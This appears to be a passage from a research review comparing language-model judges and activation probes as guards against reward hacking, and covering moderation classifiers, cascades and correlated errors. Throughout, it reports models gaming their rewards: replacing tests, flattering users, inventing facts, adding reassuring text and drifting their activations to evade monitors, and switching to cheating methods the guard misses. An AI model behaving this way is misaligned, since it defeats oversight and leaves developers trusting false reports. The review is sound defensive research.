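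The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only about 9% to being correct or avoiding faults. The model could raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting, even if some of the facts were wrong. The sales company could make the same mistake with a rubric that requires usage figures, an explanation and a clear next step, since the storage message would get full marks.

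The study is limited because its checkers are also language models, the researchers ran each training setup only once, and they didn't change the weights to test whether the imbalance caused the decline. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list, but faults that no criterion mentions still go unpenalised.

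In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a model learns to exploit a flaw in its judge. They deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. The trained model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On a medical benchmark, a model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, while one trained without any bonus scored 47.4. A short trial run could easily end before the hacking starts, especially since the scores of Liu and colleagues' models took at least 700 steps to jump.

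### Reasoning without a stated purpose

These experiments varied whether judges reasoned, how they learned, how accurate they were or what criteria they applied. None compared two otherwise identical judges, only one of which was given a rule's purpose. More reasoning effort made some models in Nunes and colleagues' study less textualist, but it has mixed effects on judges that developers prompt but don't fine-tune on labels, as the next section describes.

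Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judging with and without rubrics comes closest to testing whether it helps to judge by a rubric's purpose. When the same three models could consider whether an answer was correct, relevant and good overall, they rejected many answers that they had approved when following a rubric. That gives some support to judging by purpose. But the trained model had never been rewarded for getting these judges' approval without a rubric. If it had been, it might have found their mistakes too, as Liu and colleagues' model found one that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 shared.

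## Does a prompted judge outlast a label-trained probe during training?

In the closest direct comparison so far, neither guard kept working when researchers simply penalised whatever it flagged. With a more careful design, the judge did about as well as the probe on one task and far better on another. A probe is a small label-trained classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. For this comparison, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained the same small language model against each guard on tasks with a known loophole (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026).

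### Three tasks with a known loophole

The trained model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. Each task rewarded it for something useful but left a loophole it could exploit.

| Task | Source of reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points if the program passes its tests, 0.5 if it compiles | The model can replace the tests with its own |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer | Half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
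| Biographies | Points for detail, correctness and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

In each case, an answer can satisfy the scoring procedure but defeat its purpose, as the storage message does with the sales company's definition. The guard was meant to stop the model from producing such answers. The researchers ran every setup with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. With no guard, all ten coding runs ended in hacking, meaning that hacks outnumbered correct answers.

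The probe learned from labelled examples in other domains: lies, flattery and deliberately poor work for coding, flattery for medical chat, and invented facts for biographies. The judge was Qwen3-235B, a model almost 60 times the size of the one in training. The researchers set a cut-off for each guard's score, meant to flag about 5% of honest answers by mistake. The judge had a small advantage because they set its cut-off using labelled examples of the hack itself, while they set the coding probe's using only examples from the other domains.

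### How close the judge comes to a purposive judge

The judge's prompt explained how the evaluation worked but did not mention the loophole. It defined reward hacking as manipulating the evaluation to appear successful instead of genuinely completing the task. To apply this definition, the judge has to consider a test's purpose as well as its literal requirements, which is the main part of purposive judging. The prompt also told the judge not to trust any explanation in the answer and to focus on what the answer actually did.

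The judge falls short in other ways. It had no written rule to interpret, and the prompt hardly explained why anyone wanted the task done. In most runs it had to reply with a single number, which doesn't show whether it considered the purpose. The medical prompt also nearly gave away the loophole by mentioning that the evaluator gave some credit for matching "the user's framing". Most importantly, no second judge received the same prompt without the account of reward hacking, so the experiment compares two whole guards and can't show what knowing the purpose contributed.

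### Simple penalties failed

In the simplest coding setup, the model lost 3 points whenever the guard flagged its answer, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in hacking, whichever guard the researchers used. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, while those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

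The judge and the probe both missed many hacks from the start, although the paper describes some of the guards that models evaded as highly accurate. On a set of answers collected beforehand, the judge caught 67% of hacks and the probe 51%. The judge's overall accuracy was 86%, higher than its catch rate because it seldom flagged honest answers.

The researchers also made artificial guards by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real guards at preventing hacking and preserving problem-solving. The 70% guard's result is more surprising, because both real guards were more accurate than that before training (86% for the judge and 76% for the probe).

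### Why the pattern of errors matters

Wong and colleagues explain the result by comparing the average rewards for hacking and for honest work. Suppose the guard is 90% accurate and its errors are random. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, but the guard removes 3 of them nine times in ten, which leaves an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. If the guard wrongly flagged one honest attempt in ten, an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or about 1.25, which is more than a hack earned.

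The model can't raise the 0.8 by changing how it hacks, because the guard's misses are random. If a hack gets past the guard once, the guard will probably catch it the next time. Now suppose that another guard also misses one hack in ten at first, but always the ones that come with a polite explanation. A model that adds the explanation every time earns the full 3.5, because this guard then catches none of its hacks.

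This also means that the earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts applies less to training than to deployment. If a guard's errors are random, an agent that tries 100 messages will probably get one through, and one may be enough in deployment. But training depends on average reward, and the agent can't learn from a lucky pass how to write the next message.

Random errors alone don't make a guard safe. By the same arithmetic, a hack earns more points on average than an honest attempt under a guard with 70% accuracy (1.4 versus 0.65). The artificial 70% guard looks good mainly because the real guards mostly failed. The sales company can't build such a guard either, because it would already need the correct verdicts. Adding random errors to its existing classifier would leave the classifier's old pattern of errors in place.

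Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested patterned errors by using a guard that deliberately missed some kinds of cheating. Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game in which it could cheat in three ways. The guard flagged every use of one method and never flagged the other two. After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the model never used the flagged method, but it used one of the unflagged methods in about 26% of its answers, up from 1.6% before training. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the guard's reports could have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

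In one of their toy tasks, a much smaller model earned extra reward for padding its answers with words such as "actually". The guard detected three of the four rewarded words, and the penalised model learned to use the fourth, "indeed", consistently. These guards were simple programs, neither probes nor judges, and Wong co-wrote the paper, so the result isn't fully independent support. But it shows the effect of a blind spot more cleanly than an experiment with a real guard could.

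### How the model evaded each guard

A model can evade a probe by writing kinds of hacks that the probe already misses, or its activations can shift so that the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues separated the two by having the probe score each answer twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the original model's. They call the difference representation drift. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first found hacks that the probe missed, and drift followed once hacking had become common. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

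The penalty alone caused drift, even though the model had no access to the probe's workings. The drift was mostly confined to the layer the probe read and a neighbouring layer. A judge that reads only the text is immune to this kind of evasion, because the model can change the verdict only by changing what it writes.

The model's hacks came with more reassurance when the judge was penalising them. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks with no guard and 29% with the judge. Printed test results with tidy labels rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was less accurate on hacks with these features, even though its prompt had warned it about explanations.

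The evidence that reassurance caused the failures is weaker than those increases suggest. Each feature had a correlation of only about −0.03 with the judge's errors. Comments inside the code had a stronger correlation, −0.12, but became less common. Introductions before the code became almost twice as common, but the judge was more accurate on hacks that had one. Reassuring text probably helped the model somewhat, but the analysis doesn't identify a single trick that explains the judge's failure.

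Training the model against one judge also made other judges less accurate on its answers. In three runs against Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, none of which had played any part in the training. The estimates have a margin of about 15 to 20 points either way, but all three judges clearly lost accuracy. If the sales company trained its agent against one judge and checked the results with another, the second judge might share many of the first one's new misses.

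### Stronger judges and a more specific probe

When the researchers used different judges as the guard in training, the more capable ones held up better, which their accuracy before training would not have predicted. GLM 5.1 scored 85% on the collected answers, slightly below Qwen3-235B's 86%, but models trained against GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen. The researchers caution that they need to test more judges to be sure of the trend.

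GLM's success as a guard is a little surprising, given how much accuracy it lost on answers from the runs against Qwen. Perhaps a strong judge catches the first crude hacks often enough that the model being trained never refines them.

Qwen3-235B was a more accurate judge at the end of training when it reasoned before answering, while GLM 5.1 was less accurate. When GLM reasoned, it seemed to give more weight to comments that justified replacing the tests. Reasoning can help a judge see through an excuse or lead it to accept one. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also accepted false premises and reasoned consistently from them.

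Training the probe on the loophole itself improved it the most. The researchers let three unguarded runs learn to hack, labelled their answers and trained a new probe on them. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as the guard, none broke out into hacking and the activations did not drift. On seven other seeds, the new probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted by −0.32 on average, at least as much as with the original probe.

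Drift can weaken a probe even if the model never hacks. In one run with a very sensitive version of the original probe, the model produced no hacks, so every flag was a false alarm. The model's activations shifted until the false alarms almost disappeared. After the run, the probe caught only 48% of a set of known hacks, down from 89% before. If the model had started to hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks, and nothing in the model's answers would have warned the developers.

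The sales company could build a similar classifier by training an agent without a guard and labelling the disguised sales messages it produces. As with any retraining, staff would have to recognise the disguises, and the classifier would be trained only on those that appeared in those runs.

Both guards worked better on easier problems. With no guard, 60% of coding runs on an easy problem set ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set. The model probably gains less from hacking on easier problems because honest attempts earn more. If it can solve 50% of the problems instead of 35%, an honest attempt earns 1.7 points on average under the 90% guard instead of 1.25. Similarly, the sales agent would have less to gain from gaming its guard if honest messages brought in upgrades reasonably often.

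### Penalising, screening out and setting aside

A developer can exclude flagged answers from training instead of subtracting points for them. With the probe, this method, called screening, eliminated drift because the model no longer had a penalty to avoid. Some runs still hacked because the model could learn from hacks that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit with the judge.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs, because the labels defined a hack too narrowly. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem. These stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests and eventually hacked. A judge told to object to any interference with the tests might have screened out these answers.

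Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the model from learning to hack. Heavier penalties reduced hacking, but they also made the guard's verdict a larger part of the reward, so the model gained more by evading it. The risk of evasion was greatest when the penalty rose in proportion to the guard's score, because the model could then gain reward from small reductions in that score. When this kind of penalty had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed. The models in those runs gave useless answers, such as a line of code that made no attempt at the problem, because the probe did not flag them.

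Ward and colleagues propose keeping the guard out of the reward. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Answers that the guard flags update only one set, which they delete after training, while all other answers update both. Fooling the guard earns the model no extra reward, and since the flagged way of cheating still earns reward during training, the model is under little pressure to find another. At the same time, they train the model, with the disposable set switched off, on a separate task that has no loophole.

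In the arithmetic game, deleting the disposable set brought every kind of cheating close to zero. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. The method still needs a guard that recognises at least some of the cheating, and most tests of it have used small models and simple tasks.

### Medical chat and biographies

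Wong and colleagues applied lessons from the coding task to the other two tasks. They lowered both guards' cut-offs to catch more hacks and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge and used the probe for screening instead of penalties. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a guard.

| Task | Guard | Simple penalty | Improved design |
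|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved guards reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole. The probe did so despite being a poor classifier. At its new cut-off, it caught 75% of the hacks in a separate test but also flagged 48% of the honest answers. Because the researchers used the probe for screening, its false alarms only removed material from training, and the model's medical accuracy was just 1.2 points lower than without a guard. A sales company could tolerate this guard in training, but not as a filter that blocked half of its customers' mail.

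The guards differed greatly only on the biographies. The probe caught 68% of invented-fact hacks in the test but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. The judge suppressed the hacking completely, but only with both the lower cut-off and the more capable model. This improved judge recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The average share of correct facts was 32%, compared with 11% without a guard and 49% for models trained without the loophole.

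### How far the comparison can be trusted

The judge's success with biographies may have little to do with reasoning about purpose. A very large language model stores a great deal of information about famous people, so it can recognise a false date or an award that someone never won. The probe depends on what a model with 4 billion parameters represents internally, which may not include the correct date. A fairer comparison would use a label-trained classifier built on the same large model as the judge, but the experiment didn't include one.

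The trained model was also small and wrote no reasoning, and a larger one might find subtler ways around either guard. All three loopholes were known in advance, so the researchers could measure hacking whether or not the guard detected it. In medical chat, however, they used Qwen3-235B, the same model as the original judge, to label whether an answer agreed with the doctor's. People agreed with its labels in 96% of 50 cases, so the overlap is probably a minor problem.

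One result is more favourable to probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the main source of reward to teach Gemma-3-12B to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. The resulting system was 58% less likely to state false information than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer mistakes by itself. The rest came from corrections it made when the probes, still running after training, flagged a doubtful claim.

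Prasad and colleagues' probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore couldn't lower its score by shifting its own activations, but it could still write text that the probes misjudged. Wong and colleagues' models first gamed their probe by writing such text, so a frozen copy alone would not have protected it. Prasad and colleagues also trained their probes on the same kind of text that the model went on to write, and they multiplied the probe's score by a judge's ratings for clarity and relevance. Both choices probably made gaming harder.

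Nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison between judge and probe. A commenter on *Mitigating Reward Hacking through RL Training Interventions*, a Manifund request to fund the project's early computing costs, reports that the code "replicates" but gives no figures and doesn't mention this comparison.

The project's claims have become more cautious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an abstract on the ICLR site, reported that the best methods matched training without a loophole and caused no significant increase in hacking. A later abstract on the ICML site, for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, claimed that better guards cut hacking in medical chat and biographies "from 70-100% to 0%". The full paper claims a return to the original model's level for only some methods, and states that none completely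 prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

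## How do the two compare in ordinary use, and can they be combined?

When nobody is trying to get past the guard, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels for a rule may well be more accurate than a judge that only reads the rule, and it costs far less to run. The judge is the better choice when a company has few labels or changes its rules often. A company can use both, but the second guard usually adds less protection than you would expect from its accuracy, because the two tend to miss some of the same messages.

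### A judge that reads written rules

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. A developer gives one of them written rules and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the rules before it gives a verdict.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In one, the model received several policies (sets of rules) at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the content correctly under all of them. OpenAI calls this score multi-policy accuracy.

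| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall (R), the share of violations that the guard flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both P and R are high.

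F1 also depends on how common violations are. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. In 5,000 such prompts, a guard with 80% precision and 80% recall catches 280 of the 350 toxic ones and wrongly flags 70 others, or 1.5% of the harmless ones. If the same guard, with the same error rates, screens 100,000 sales messages of which 100 break the rule, it catches 80 and wrongly flags about 1,500. Its precision drops to 5% and its F1 to just under 10%.

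OpenAI's tables don't include a label-trained classifier, but the report states, without figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It suggests training one for more complex risks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) repeats the caveat but also recommends the reasoning model for highly nuanced subjects that are difficult for small classifiers. The two recommendations are compatible if the choice depends mainly on how many good labels a company can get.

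The figures also don't show what a judge gains from knowing a rule's purpose. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that developers write instructions, definitions, criteria and examples, but its template has no section for the reason behind a rule. A developer can add one, but if they don't, the model may just check the content against each criterion.

### Tests by other researchers

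*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank Capital One, compared the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard with guards trained on fixed categories of harm. It used five public safety datasets and its own set of written rules.

| Guard | Public datasets (average F1) | Written rules (F1) | Seconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.8% | 73.7% | 0.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 77.5% | 1.4 |
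| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 91.2% | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.6% | 86.6% | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.8% | 77.7% | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.8% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases only | 90.8% | 88.2% | 7.5 |

The judge clearly beat the two classifiers here, but that doesn't contradict OpenAI's caveat, which was about classifiers trained for the task at hand. Llama Guard and WildGuard learned their own developers' definitions of harm.

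AdaGuard is Capital One's own model, so its results need independent confirmation. It writes out reasoning only for rules it predicts will be hard to apply to the text. In training, the researchers ran it on the same cases with and without reasoning. They gave it the largest reward (+1.5) when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty (−1.25) when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong.

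Classifiers do better than language models when they have labels for the exact task. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that a classifier with only 110 million parameters sorted reports of political events correctly 79.7% of the time, while the best commercial language model tested, given no training examples, managed 65.9%. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar gap on 900 Reddit comments about misinformation, with an average F1 of 0.62 for the classifier and 0.50 for the best language model. Neither task involved safety rules, but both results suggest that a few hundred or a few thousand good labels can help more than a much larger model.

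### Following the rules it was given

Judges become much less reliable when rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a chatbot conversation had broken. The easiest rule sets had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed such rules in invented terms, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table shows how often each model listed all the broken rules and no others.

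| Model | How it received the rules | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All together | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All together | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a severe test, because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 52% of the time. But the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large for longer lists alone to explain. Judging one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, partly because the researchers had already gathered the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule.

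Some of the errors were the kind critics expect from classifiers. Models matched keywords in the conversation without checking who said them or whether the speaker denied them. They also applied exceptions because of a single suggestive phrase, although the rest of the conversation showed the exception didn't apply. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly with the harder lists, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard-20b lost accuracy at high reasoning effort in Capital One's tests.

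A judge may also reach the right verdict without relying on the rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by deleting only the rule that a piece of content had broken, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". With a small Qwen model, the verdict changed in 64% of cases, or 82% when the model reasoned. With DynaGuard, a larger guard trained to apply written rules, it changed in only 36%. Merely reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%. A model that calls most things safe would do well on the deletion test, so the test may overstate how closely Qwen followed the rules. But DynaGuard was evidently judging much of the content by its own standard of harm.

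Other developers have tried to train this habit out. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a 9-billion-parameter model and a training method meant to teach it to interpret rules instead of memorising them. They report that it equals or beats frontier models across seven kinds of harm. Such results can depend heavily on the test. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a separate guard also called AdaGuard, reports that the guard's 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on one set of user-defined rules and 71.8% on another.

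### What a verdict costs

A guard has to read every message, though the great majority break no rule. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. Small classifiers need far less computation. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports delays up to 16.6 times shorter than those of guards based on larger language models, with similar accuracy.

Probes need even less computation, because they reuse numbers the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

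Changing a rule takes less effort with the judge than with the classifier. If the sales company decides that messages about expiring cards may mention prices, it can add a sentence to the judge's instructions and test the new version the same day. For the classifier, staff have to find the affected examples, relabel them and retrain it. But the company can't keep adding sentences to the judge's instructions. According to OpenAI's user guide, early tests suggested that rules work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, and each additional set of rules slightly reduces accuracy.

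The judge can also explain its verdict, which helps staff find a badly worded rule or answer a complaint. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include invented content and may not reflect the rules it was given. The deletion test is a better check because it doesn't depend on the explanation. If the company removes the ban on promotional messages and the judge still blocks the storage message, the ban wasn't the reason for the verdict, even if the explanation cited it.

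### Sending doubtful cases to the judge

In a cascade, a guard that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm, using small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to review.

Based on Capital One's timings, if Llama Guard checked every message and sent 5.5% of them to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at medium effort, the average verdict would take about 2 seconds instead of 22. The selected messages would still take about 23 seconds each. OpenAI sometimes avoids that wait by running Safety Reasoner in the background and intervening if it finds a problem.

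A cascade blocks a message only if both guards flag it, so it raises fewer false alarms than either guard alone but misses more violations. If each guard misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, and their errors are independent, the cascade misses 19% of violations and wrongly flags 0.04% of honest messages.

| Arrangement | Violations that pass | Honest messages blocked |
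|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 2% |
| Cascade | 19% | 0.04% |
| Both read everything and either can block | 1% | 4% |

The cascade misses 10% of violations at the first stage and another 9% at the second. A developer can avoid most of the extra misses by setting the classifier to flag more messages. If the classifier missed only 1% of violations and flagged 10% of honest messages, the cascade would pass about 11% of violations and block 0.2% of honest messages.

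That adjustment may not help with the storage message. It looks like an ordinary account update, so the classifier passes it with high confidence, and the judge never receives the kind of message it is best suited to catch. The company could also send the judge a random 1% of what the classifier passes. If the agent got 10,000 messages with the same new disguise past the classifier, about 100 would reach the judge.

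### Turning a written rule into labels

Anthropic combined the approaches differently in its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with dangerous weapons. It wrote a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language, covering both forbidden content and permitted content, such as college chemistry homework, and used it to generate synthetic training examples. The classifiers learn from labels that come from interpreting these rules.

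Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version of the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor, a cascade in which a probe reads Claude's activations in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the additional compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%.

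In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% reduction from the original, based on the earlier figure of 0.38%. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the previous generation refused 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. A two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036%, slightly less than the newest system, but the newest system uses much less compute.

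The sales company could copy the method by giving a language model its rule and the reason for it, then asking for thousands of disguised sales messages and honest notices. A classifier trained on them might learn to recognise false deadlines even if the company's archive contained none. It would then have learned to apply the rule according to its purpose without being given the rule, which makes the two kinds of guard less distinct.

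The classifier still can't use the purpose to judge a disguise unlike any of the generated ones. It also learns the language model's mistakes, like any classifier trained on a model's labels.

The two approaches also overlap because language-model judges can be trained on labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts, so labels shaped how it interprets rules. DynaGuard's poor result on the deletion test suggests that a model trained to apply written rules can end up relying on its training instead of the rule it is given.

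### Two guards and the misses they share

Suppose the company lets either of two guards block a message, and each misses 10% of violations. Of 1,000 violating messages, 100 get past the first guard. If the guards' errors are independent, the second guard misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all violations pass. If the second guard instead misses half of those 100, 5% of all violations pass.

Published measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of statements were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

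n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For nine judges, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/r, or about 2.6, independent judges.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a similar set of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, even when they used the correct answers.

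*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Neither study tested guards on rule violations. But if two guards that each miss 10% of violations had the correlation Kohli found, about 4.5% of violations would get past both guards, close to the 5% in the example.

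Messages that both guards miss matter more once the agent is trained. A message that gets past only one guard is blocked and brings the agent no reward, so the agent learns to write messages that get past both. The calculation from the first section shows this effect, with the same rewards, β and starting share of sales messages.

| Guards | Sales messages that pass before training | Share of the agent's output that is passing sales messages after training |
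|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 97% |
| Two guards, half of misses shared | 5% | 94% |
| Two guards, independent errors | 1% | 77% |

Independence reduces the misses tenfold, but the agent still ends up writing mostly sales messages that pass. The calculation assumes that the agent can find these messages and that a type of message that passes once will pass again. Adding a guard helps more if it makes shared misses so rare that the agent never finds one. A similar judge is less likely to do that, because evasions learned against one judge often work on others.

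A company should choose guards that fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. However, the probe was trained on scores from another Constitutional Classifier, so an error in the constitution could affect both guards.

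The same problem would arise if the sales company used one language model both to label the classifier's examples and to act as the judge. Both guards would then share that model's interpretation of the rule, and perhaps its bias toward text from related models. A classifier trained on labels from the company's own staff would probably complement the judge better, even if it were slightly less accurate on its own.
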